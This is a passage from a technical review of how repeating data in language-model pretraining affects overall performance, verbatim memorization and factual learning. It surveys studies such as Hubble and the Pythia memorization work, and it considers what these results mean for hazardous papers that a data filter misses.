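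The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the test run. Zhou and colleagues used only a sixteenth of the articles in the test run, so that each mixture repeated them as many times as it would in the full run. The test's estimate of the best share of web text was then off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. When the scarce source was biomedical abstracts from PubMed, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

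The method raised the error from 25 points to 55 for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. That model needed about 24 passes over the articles, and a sixteenth of the articles is only 7 million tokens, which is probably too little to learn from. The method also loses its advantage if the developer can run several longer tests. For the largest model, ordinary extrapolation from four test runs of increasing length was more accurate, but those runs together used 94 percent as many tokens as the full run.

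The same mismatch can affect research on hazardous documents. If researchers test a filter in a short run, they might train the model on each missed document once, while a developer who uses the same mixture in a run sixteen times as long would train on each one sixteen times.

### A strict filter or a broader one

A developer can also avoid repetition by loosening the quality filter, since a larger source needs fewer passes to fill the same share of the mixture. Two studies also appear to conflict on whether this is better than repeating the more strictly filtered data.

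*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compares the RefinedWeb collection with DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered dataset containing the best tenth of RefinedWeb's documents. Ten passes over DCLM-baseline produced better models than one pass over the tenfold larger RefinedWeb. The result held across a wide range of compute budgets, up to models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

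Ten passes over the strictly filtered text outscored the broader collection only when the weight decay was raised. At the standard setting, the largest model's average score on 22 tasks was 0.550 after one pass over new, strictly filtered text and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523.

Sedova and colleagues, by contrast, found that a broader filter worked better than repeating a narrow slice. They compared the top 1 percent of a web dataset, limited to 26 million tokens, with less strict selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1 percent and 2.33 with documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles.

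The two experiments tested very different amounts of repetition:

| | Fang and colleagues | Sedova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 12.6 billion parameters | About 100 million parameters |
| Unique tokens in the strict source | 25 billion | 26 million |
| Passes over the strict source | 10 | At least 115 by the end of the run |
| Other training text | None | New web text |
| Weight decay | Raised for repeated data | Constant |
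| Measure | Average score on 22 tasks | Loss on the text used to train the quality filter |

The figure of 115 comes from the smallest share Sedova and colleagues tested, 10 percent. Ten percent of 30 billion tokens is 3 billion, which is 115 times the size of the slice. So their comparison doesn't show that ten passes over a strict selection are too many.

Their other runs support this reading. When all the selections had about the same number of tokens, and so the same number of passes, the stricter selection always did better. When the researchers made every selection ten times larger, documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles did better than the broader band throughout training, whereas in the original experiment the broader band overtook them after about 5 billion tokens. Fang and colleagues also expect their result to reverse if data becomes much scarcer relative to compute. A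 couple of passes over the broader collection would then probably be better than many over the strict one.

A developer can also repeat some documents in a source more than others. Fang and colleagues chose how many copies of each document to include in their training sets based on its quality score. When they had plenty of text to choose from, one copy of each of the best documents was enough. When text was scarcer, the best method gave the top documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer. It scored 41.2 on the 22 tasks, compared with 40.4 for spreading the copies evenly.

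Under such a scheme, the source's repetition count is only an average. A hazardous paper that the hazard filter missed would get more passes than average if the quality filter scored it highly, which is plausible for a clear and detailed technical text.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Repeating a small source can also make a model worse overall. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them new and the rest copies of a small sample. In the best-known case, they repeated 0.1 percent of the data 100 times, so the copies made up 10 percent of the run. A model with 800 million parameters then performed about as well on new text as one with 400 million.

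The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. If a sample is large and repeats only a few times, the model cannot memorize it. If it is tiny and repeats thousands of times, memorizing it takes little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorize the sample, but doing so takes a lot of its capacity. The damage peaked at about the time the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, which gives developers a warning sign.

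A rough calculation shows why training would push a model into this trade. Hernandez and colleagues put the loss at about 2.0 for an 800-million-parameter model and 2.2 for a model half that size. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly and does only as well as the smaller model on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training favours the trade even though it makes the model worse on text it hasn't seen.

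The overall loss also understated the harm. When repeated text made up 3 percent of the run and was repeated the most harmful number of times, the loss on new text rose by no more than it would have if the model had been 15 percent smaller. But the model performed like one a third of its size on a copying test, in which it had to predict a paragraph that had already appeared several times in its input.

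Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that as few as two repeats might significantly damage models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but this shouldn't be applied to current models. They assumed training on 100 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter for a model with 200 billion parameters, and they expected longer training to reduce the damage. They also repeated an arbitrary sample of the ordinary training data, so the repetition had no particular benefit, whereas a developer repeats scientific papers because they are more useful than the text they displace.

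At the repetition counts developers are more likely to choose, the side effects seem small. Li and colleagues held the share of mathematics constant and replaced new mathematical text with two or four passes over a smaller amount. The loss on news articles and on papers from the arXiv preprint server barely changed. They also cite a 2026 follow-up to the Anthropic study, in which Chudnovsky and colleagues varied both the size of the repeated subset and the number of repeats. The follow-up again found that a moderately large subset repeated a moderate number of times can do more damage than a larger one repeated less or a smaller one repeated more. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid very high repetition counts, but not repetition altogether.

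### What developers disclose

To work out how often a model saw a source, an outsider needs to know the source's size after filtering, its share of the mixture at each stage of training, and the length of the run. Developers of fully open models can publish all of these. Sedova and colleagues cite two openly documented model families, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, as recent examples of training on carefully tuned mixtures. Meta stated directly that Galactica, an older model, was trained for 4.25 passes over a mostly scientific dataset.

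Even a published count of repetitions can be too low, because datasets contain copies that nobody intended to include. DCLM-baseline's creators, for example, removed duplicates only within separate portions of the data, since comparing every document with every other would have been difficult at that scale. Fang and colleagues found that 33 percent of the documents were near-duplicates in a small version of the dataset and 83 percent in a version built from twenty times as many web archive files. If removing the duplicates would leave 17 percent of the documents in the larger version, each distinct document appears about six times on average. A developer who trains on that version for one epoch and reports it as one has in effect made about six passes.

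The quality filter makes this worse. Fang and colleagues found that the documents it selects tend to have more near-copies than the ones it rejects. Scientific papers could have a similar problem, since one paper may exist as a preprint, a journal article and a page in a web crawl. Eight passes over a corpus with three versions of a paper would show the model much the same content 24 times. U in the formula should therefore be the number of tokens left after removing near-copies, which is often smaller than the published size of the dataset.

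Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most frontier models. Fang and colleagues note that frontier developers say little about their filtering pipelines, citing the reports on GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Anyone can download the parameters of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but that doesn't make the calculation possible. Llama 3's total of 15 trillion training tokens is public, but calculating a repetition count also requires the size and share of each source. To find out how often such a model was trained on a particular scientific paper, an outsider would have to estimate it from the model's behaviour, for example by testing how much of the paper it can reproduce.

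## Verbatim memorization and how it grows with repetition

An outsider can check whether a model has memorized a passage from a paper verbatim by prompting it with the opening and seeing whether it continues word for word. Repeating the paper in the training data makes this more likely, but the result also depends on the size of the model, the amount of other text between the copies and the wording of the prompt.

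### What the tests measure

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used a common test for verbatim memorization. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it produce the most probable token at each step. The sequence counted as memorized if the model's next 32 tokens all matched the original.

For partial matches, they reported the share of tokens that matched the original at the same position. In one of their examples, the original continues "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Only the first three of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.3, although most of the original words are there. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the insertions, deletions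 and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. By that measure, the continuation is four edits away from the original.

The strict test can also give different results on different computers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software.

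A model can pass the test for verbatim memorization without having trained on the passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model completed 74.4 percent of the test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data. To measure the effect of training on a passage, researchers need to compare a model that trained on it with one that did not. The difference in how well the two models predict the passage is called counterfactual memorization. This measure is more relevant to a hazardous paper that a filter missed, because removing the paper would remove only what the model could not have worked out from other text.

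Memorization is also different from overfitting, which raises the average loss on unseen text of the same kind. Suppose a model makes eight passes over a million scientific papers. Between the fourth pass and the eighth, its loss on unseen papers falls from 2.40 to 2.35, so it is not overfitting. Over the same period, it memorizes a 50-token passage from one of those papers, and its errors in continuing that passage fall from ten to zero.

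Real models also memorize while they are still improving. Eichin and colleagues found that within the first 1 percent of Pythia-1B's training, the loss on sequences it would eventually memorize differed from the loss on similar sequences. By step 10,000, about 7 percent of the way through training, the model correctly predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in the sequences it would memorize, while its score on a basic grammar test was only just levelling off. A developer watching the average loss for signs of overfitting would therefore see none while much of the memorization takes place.

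### Copies, model size and prompt length

Early work on memorization focused on accidental duplicates. Lee et al. and Kandpal et al. showed that removing these duplicates from the training data reduces memorization. Carlini et al. found that a passage is easier to extract from a model when the training data contains more copies of it, when the model is larger, and when the prompt is longer.

Duan and colleagues found that memorization in the open models Pythia-1B and Amber-7B rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from one copy to ten adds as much memorization as going from ten to a hundred. They measured how simple a text was by how far a compression program could shrink it, and found that simple text needed fewer copies to be memorized than complex text.

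These curves are averages, so they give little assurance about any particular document. Biderman and colleagues point out that models still memorize a substantial amount of text after developers remove duplicates. They also tested whether a small model's behaviour predicts what a larger one will memorize. Of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized, the 1-billion-parameter model had memorized only 51 percent, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, only 20 percent. The largest model had memorized 96 percent of what the smallest had. A small test run can therefore identify passages that are easy to memorize, but a larger model may also memorize others.

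Larger models may need fewer repeats partly because memorizing some data makes them better at memorizing more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of zeros and ones, with no meaning or structure to learn. The amount a model could store grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, and larger models memorized each sequence after fewer repetitions. Models that had already memorized many random sequences also memorized new ones faster. If the same holds for ordinary text, training on a lot of repeated material could help a model memorize a rare document faster, but scientific prose is very different from random digits.

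Eichin and colleagues got a different result in Pythia. They found that larger models forget less, but did not find that they memorize faster. Either faster memorization or less forgetting would leave a larger model with more memorized text at the end of training, and would explain why small models are poor predictors of memorization in larger ones.

### The Hubble experiments

Naturally occurring duplicates make it hard to isolate the effect of repetition, because popular or formulaic text tends to have more copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this by deciding at random how many copies of each text to insert into the training data. They used book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, court cases, conversations and benchmark questions, and inserted each one 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that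 the copy counts would be accurate.

The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without insertions). The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the shorter run and 0.016 percent of the longer one. The models with insertions did as well on general benchmarks as those without.

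One test measured how well the model's loss alone could distinguish the inserted texts from similar texts that the researchers had left out. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text had a lower loss than a randomly chosen left-out text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
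|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test detected almost no trace of a single copy. Its results went from weak at four copies to nearly perfect at 64. Developers are likely to choose repetition counts in this range for scarce sources, so going from four passes to sixteen could matter a lot for individual documents even though it changes the average loss little.

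A model can have a lower loss on a text without being able to recite it. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but differences in exact reproduction began to appear only at 16. Recall also depends on how much information the prompt contains. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could identify a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included the rest of the biography, but much less often if the prompt gave only the person's name.

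The main finding is that models memorize repeated passages less when the corpus contains more other text. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. Testing two corpus sizes shows the direction of the effect, but not whether five times the copies in five times the text would have exactly the same result.

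Dilution also requires the number of copies to stay the same as the run gets longer. If scientific papers keep a constant share of the mixture, the number of passes over them grows with the run, so the extra text does not make each paper rarer.

### Forgetting when exposure stops

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the same passages during only part of each run. The finished model had not memorized passages inserted in the first quarter. Inserting them in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run.

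Fitting all the copies into a quarter of the run also puts them closer together, which could increase memorization by itself. But the copies in the first quarter were just as close together, and the model forgot them, so timing must matter a great deal. This is a drawback of saving the best data for the final stage of training, as many developers do, because a hazardous paper in that data would get its extra passes when the model is most likely to retain it.

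Eichin and colleagues offer an explanation for why frequently repeated passages need continued exposure. They compared sequences that Pythia had memorized from more than five copies in the training data with those it had memorized from five or fewer. They then simulated training steps at different points in the run and measured how each step changed the model's predictions for those sequences.

In Pythia-1B, training on other text and weight decay both tended to undo what the model had learned about the sequences with many copies, and each new copy restored what had been lost. The model stored the sequences with few copies in ways that other text hardly disturbed, so they did not need restoring. In larger models, the forgetting was weaker. This fits the Hubble result. The evidence is limited because the researchers used 32 sequences of each kind and had to approximate the training steps,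 since Pythia's public files leave out some of the information needed to reconstruct them exactly.

Their comparison also helps to explain why a model memorizes a few passages after very little exposure. If it needs many copies to memorize most passages, those few must be unusual in some way. A developer therefore can't assume that every document with a low repetition count is safe, even if the average document is.

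### Passages that only seem forgotten

A model that fails to recite a passage may still contain it. Duan and colleagues found this with passages that appeared only once in Pythia-1B's deduplicated training data. They chose complex passages, which are harder to guess, and tested the model on them at intervals between training steps 10,000 and 43,000. Individual passages became easier or harder to recover from one test to the next, but there was no overall trend towards forgetting.

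The model appeared to become able to reproduce some passages again without seeing them again in training. At step 10,000, its 64-token continuation differed from the original by more than 50 edits, but at some point in the next 10,000 steps the difference fell below ten. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization.

To check whether the information was already present at step 10,000, they added a small amount of random noise to all the model's parameters. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages that the model had never appeared to memorize or had not yet seen, so the 200 attempts alone can't account for the result. They also left the parameters unchanged and drew 200 random continuations at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is, but this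 did not reliably recover the latent passages.

However, some of these passages may not be as rare as they seem. The paper's two examples are an automated message from a technical support channel and a website disclaimer. Both look like boilerplate that would exist in many slightly different versions. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that apparent memorization after a single exposure is often a reconstruction of such templates, and that verbatim memorization generally requires many repetitions. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis after excluding any passage that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another, but this would not catch a template with frequent small changes.

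Even so, latent memorization makes it harder to rely on forgetting as a safeguard. In the Hubble experiments, passages from the first quarter of training showed no sign of memorization when the finished model was tested, but Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds. Someone who downloads a model can also alter its parameters, which people using it through a company's interface usually can't do. Duan and colleagues also found that the model's loss was much lower on latently memorized passages than on passages it had not memorized, so a developer could look for retained documents simply by measuring loss instead of waiting for the model to reproduce them.

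### Long passages from books

The Hubble insertions were mostly short. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested passages of 8,192 tokens, nearly as long as a typical scientific paper. They trained models on about 83 billion tokens, 98 percent from educational web text and 2 percent from books. The book data included groups of 500 passages, and every passage in a group appeared the same number of times, between 1 and 128.

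The table shows the longest exact continuation that each model produced from a 50-token prompt. The number in brackets is how many passages reached that length. With fewer than eight copies, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
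| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

The largest model reproduced a couple of passages in full at 16 copies and dozens at 32. Smaller models also produced very long continuations, but only for a handful of passages. A developer who tested only the 1-billion-parameter model could easily underestimate the risk of 32 copies for the 8-billion-parameter model.

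These results depend heavily on where the prompt begins. During training, each passage exactly filled the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once, and the prompts in the table came from the beginning of that window. When prompts began 64 or 128 tokens later, the models reproduced much less. They reproduced more if those later prompts were longer, but never as much as with a prompt from the beginning. At the beginning of the window, longer prompts made the two smaller models reproduce less, so the earlier finding that longer prompts reveal more memorization doesn't hold in every position.

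In the same study, moving sensitive text deeper into the window greatly reduced how much of it the models could recite and didn't harm their general performance. In ordinary training, a scientific paper can start anywhere in the window, so the table probably overstates how much of a repeated paper a model would recite. But failing to recite a text is weak evidence that a model learned nothing from it, because a model can answer questions about content it can't quote.

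The book experiments are consistent with Hubble on the effects of copies and model size, but they don't test dilution, because all the models trained on the same amount of text. That amount, 83 billion tokens, is closest to Hubble's shorter runs. Hubble's results suggest that the models would have needed more copies to reproduce the same passages if the passages had been spread over 500 billion tokens.

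### Timing repeats by what the model has forgotten

Developers might also use forgetting to decide when to repeat their data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting until the model has mostly forgotten a text before showing it again. If the text is repeated too early, the model learns little from it and is more likely to overfit, while a later repeat can be almost as useful as new text.

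Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, without repetition, to measure how long it retained that text. At several points, they compared its loss on text it had already been trained on with its loss on new text. The advantage on previously seen text was greatest about 150 million tokens after the model was trained on it and had largely disappeared after 1 billion to 5 billion. The pattern was the same early and late in training.

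A second experiment repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics in a fixed order and mixed in different amounts of web text to widen the gap between repeats. With 50 million tokens of web text per pass, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes. With 150 million, it peaked after about 125, and with 800 million, after about 175. Tripling the web text from 800 million tokens made little further difference.

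These numbers are much higher than the five or six passes at which Li and colleagues found the lowest loss on mathematics. The two studies used different data and measures of success, so the higher figure doesn't establish a new general limit. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from spacing. Adding 50 million tokens of web text to each pass lengthened the gap between repeats by only 6 percent, yet the model did far better than with mathematics alone. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the added text. The best accuracy came with a gap of 950 million tokens, slightly below the 1 billion to 5 billion over which the model forgot web text, so their results only partly support the proposed rule. They describe the work as preliminary and have not built a system that schedules repeats automatically.

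They also measured a different kind of memorization, because a model can have a lower loss on a text without being able to recite it. Some trace of a text may also remain after that advantage disappears on average. In Hubble's longer run, a text with 16 copies appeared about once every 31 billion tokens, a much longer interval than Zuo and colleagues' model took to forget. The Hubble model's loss still distinguished biographies with 16 copies from unseen ones with a probability of 0.90. That model was 80 times larger and may have forgotten more slowly. Small traces of each exposure could also build up, even when an average over many texts is too coarse to detect them.

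If developers adopted this method, it could increase a model's exposure to hazardous documents that a filter missed. The schedule is designed to repeat text just as the model is forgetting it, and it makes many more passes over the data worthwhile. Both effects also apply to documents that the developer doesn't want the model to remember.

### Scattered copies and whole epochs

Most of the controlled evidence on verbatim memorization comes from experiments that scatter copies through a single pass over the data, but a developer who upweights a source usually repeats all of it, with a long gap between passes. The table shows how the experiments differ. The gaps for scattered copies are averages, the length of the run divided by the number of copies.

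| Experiment | Kind of repetition | Gap between repeats | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble, 100 billion tokens | 4 to 256 scattered copies | 0.4 to 25 billion tokens | Loss, choice of answers and continuations |
| Hubble, 500 billion tokens | 4 to 256 scattered copies | 2 to 125 billion tokens | Loss, choice of answers and continuations |
| Books mixed with web text | 2 to 128 scattered copies | 0.6 to 42 billion tokens | Continuations |
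| Books alone | 80 whole epochs | 0.08 billion tokens | Continuations |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 4 to 144 scattered copies | 1.5 to 52 billion tokens | Benchmark scores |
| Zuo and colleagues | Whole epochs in a fixed order | 0.8 to 4 billion tokens | Loss and mathematics scores |

Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark questions with their answers into a training run of 210 billion tokens, and their results support the finding that a few widely spaced copies have little effect. Four copies raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, while 144 copies raised it by 19 points. During the rest of the run, the model forgot much of what it had learned from the questions.

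In the example of a million scientific papers repeated ten times in a run of 10 trillion tokens, the average gap between repeats is a trillion tokens, eight times the longest gap in the table. Judging by dilution alone, ten passes that far apart should leave less verbatim memorization than ten copies in a Hubble run. But frontier models are much larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize from fewer copies. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger.

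Whole epochs also give the model more repeated text to store than scattered copies do. The Hubble insertions took up less than a thousandth of the training data, so each passage competed with very little other repeated text. In the upweighted corpus, a hazardous paper is one of a million that the model sees equally often. If those papers compete for limited storage, the model could memorize less of each one than the Hubble results suggest.

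The order of the repeats also matters. If a developer shuffles all the passes together, two copies of a paper can land close to each other by chance, whereas a fixed order keeps them a full pass apart. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that a repeat's training value depends on this ordering as well as on the number of repeats. Even with the same repetition count, the two schedules could differ in how much of a particular paper the model memorizes. To estimate that amount, an outsider would need to know how many times the paper appeared in training and when.

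## When repeated text becomes usable knowledge

Usable knowledge is content that a model can apply to questions worded differently from the training text. A model may be able to recite a passage without being able to answer questions about it, or the reverse. For a hazardous paper, the ability to answer questions matters more, because someone who wants help with a problem will describe it in their own words.

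Suppose a model trains ten times on a sentence about an invented town: "Velmory holds its kite festival on the first Sunday in March." It may well learn to finish the sentence, but it could do this by linking those particular words to one another. If a user then asks where to see kites in early March, it may not be able to answer.

Suppose another model trains once on each of ten different sentences about the festival. No sentence appears often enough for the model to memorize it, so it may fail to complete any of them word for word. But all ten connect the same town, event and date, and learning that connection lowers the loss on all of them. This model is more likely to answer the question, even though the fact appeared ten times in both models' training data.

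### The same words or different words

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on one repeated statement could often state a fact but not use it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when it gets cold. Some models trained on a single statement in two formats, and others trained on 24 varied examples.

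The researchers then asked new questions and graded each answer by two standards. The lenient standard accepted any answer that contained the fact, while the strict standard required a correct answer to the question. For example, if the question was how to turn the solid metal into a liquid, an answer that only described the metal's odd behaviour would meet the lenient standard but not the strict one.

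After training on the repeated statement, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient test than on the strict one. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Even after 192 training steps on the same statement, models still recalled the fact well but showed no consistent improvement in applying it. Training on 24 differently worded prompts cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though the prompts only asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it and never showed the model how to apply it.

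O'Neill and colleagues also taught models twenty facts in a row. At the end, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before training. In the median case, 69 percent of the initial increase remained.

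This setup was far from pretraining, because the models trained on one fact at a time with no ordinary text in between. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* by resuming the pretraining of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They added 36 recent documents to the usual data, consisting of computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. Besides repeating the originals, they tried paraphrases and versions that explained the content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a series of questions and answers.

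The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps with the original pretraining settings. Every trained version saw the same number of tokens about the documents. The second column gives the average log-probability of the final words of sentences closely adapted from the originals, so values closer to zero are better. The other columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

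| Added text | Log-probability of closing words | Factual questions | Questions requiring inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals only | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new explanations | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New explanations only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

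Repeating the originals typically made the closing words about 500 times as probable, but accuracy on factual questions rose by only three points. The model trained only on the new explanations was the worst of the trained models at predicting the closing words but the best at answering both kinds of question. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain its better answers, because the explanations contained the target phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did.

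How much simple paraphrasing helped depended on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step. With 64 sequences per step, a 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the same documents and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. At 256 sequences per step, exact repetition worked almost as well as paraphrasing on questions requiring inference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional ordinary text in a large batch prevents overfitting much as paraphrases do.

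Batch size could explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether paraphrasing helps models learn facts. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and found that paraphrases raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7 percent to 96.6 percent. Chang and colleagues used a batch size of 2,048 and found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse.

When a developer trains with large batches, slightly reworded copies of a paper probably add little more than exact copies would. Documents that explain the same content differently could add much more, and published research often has these in the form of reviews, theses and lecture notes. If a hazard filter misses a paper and several of these documents, the model may learn more from them than from the same number of copies of the paper.

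### Recitation and question answering on invented events

Researchers can't easily tell how often a real fact appears in training data, so Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *FictionalQA* from 100 events that GPT-4o invented. GPT-4o wrote a structured fact sheet for each event, then used the sheet to write documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on questions that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the source.

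They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent fiction and 95 percent web text, repeating the fiction whenever it ran out. They measured recitation by testing whether the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. They measured factual knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions that the models had never trained on.

The models recited almost nothing at first and more after repeated passes over the documents, and larger models fitted the text faster. The models recited almost nothing from documents held out of training at any point. Their loss on those documents first fell and then rose, which suggests an early period of general learning followed by overfitting. When the researchers raised the fiction's share to 50 or 100 percent, the models memorized the text without the early general learning.

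Question answering improved well before the strongest models could recite every document. The researchers tracked this improvement for about 500 steps, or less than five passes over the full documents. They compared answers to questions about events in the training data with answers to questions about events they had left out. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

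| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Initially wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% | 26.4% |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 25.0% |

The gain was 13.4 points for events the model had trained on and 12.9 for events it had never seen. With about 2,000 questions in one group and 1,000 in the other, a difference this small could easily arise by chance. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than learning individual facts, perhaps learning what kinds of names and phrases the fictional documents tended to contain.

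Flaws in the questions make small amounts of factual learning hard to detect. About a third of the questions offered the answer "Western and Eastern", often where it made no sense, and the untrained model often chose it. Other questions had two correct options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that their invented events overlap more than they intended. Separate loss measurements do suggest that models learned something about particular events, because they predicted a new document better after training on other documents about the same event.

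The fact sheets gave the clearest case of recitation without usable knowledge. Models trained on these lists instead of the full documents reached almost zero loss on the training text but improved least at answering questions. The fact sheets were a much smaller dataset, so the models went through them many more times in the same number of steps. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of extra repetition from the effect of less varied text.

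### The critical mixture weight

A model can learn almost nothing even from a varied source if that source makes up too little of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with synthetic biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared, they shuffled its sentences and chose new wordings from a small set of templates. They then tested whether a model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the exact answer.

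For a model with 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero until the biographies made up more than a quarter of the data, then climbed. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy was near zero when they made up 30 percent of the data and reached 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. Accuracy jumped similarly in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and also when the researchers held the share of biographies constant and increased the size of the model.

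Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the data, the smaller model learned almost none of them after training on each about 3,000 times. The larger model also learned almost none at that share, after about 200 times each. Judging by the published dataset sizes, it trained on each biography only about 100 times in the successful run with a 40 percent share. The number of repetitions is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn a fact.

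Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing a model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model can store only so much information, so it minimizes its average loss by storing the information that reduces loss most per bit. If a fact is relevant to one in every million predictions, storing one bit of it reduces average loss by a millionth of a bit. If using that bit of capacity to improve predictions of web text would reduce average loss by two millionths, the fact isn't worth storing. All the biographies appear equally often, so they become worth storing at about the same point, which produces the sudden jump.

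To work out where the threshold lies, suppose that a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A/M^α, with the same general shape as the Chinchilla law. Adding one unit of capacity lowers this loss by about αA/M^(α+1). A fact that appears with frequency f in the whole mixture saves f per unit of capacity. When the facts are a small part of the mixture, they become worth learning once f exceeds

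f_threshold ≈ αA/M^(α+1)

Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already learned the most useful patterns in web text. Using extra capacity on web text improves their predictions less, so using it to learn rare facts can be just as worthwhile.

To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar trend in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 when they tested facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. This evidence is weaker because they had to use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each fact appeared in training.

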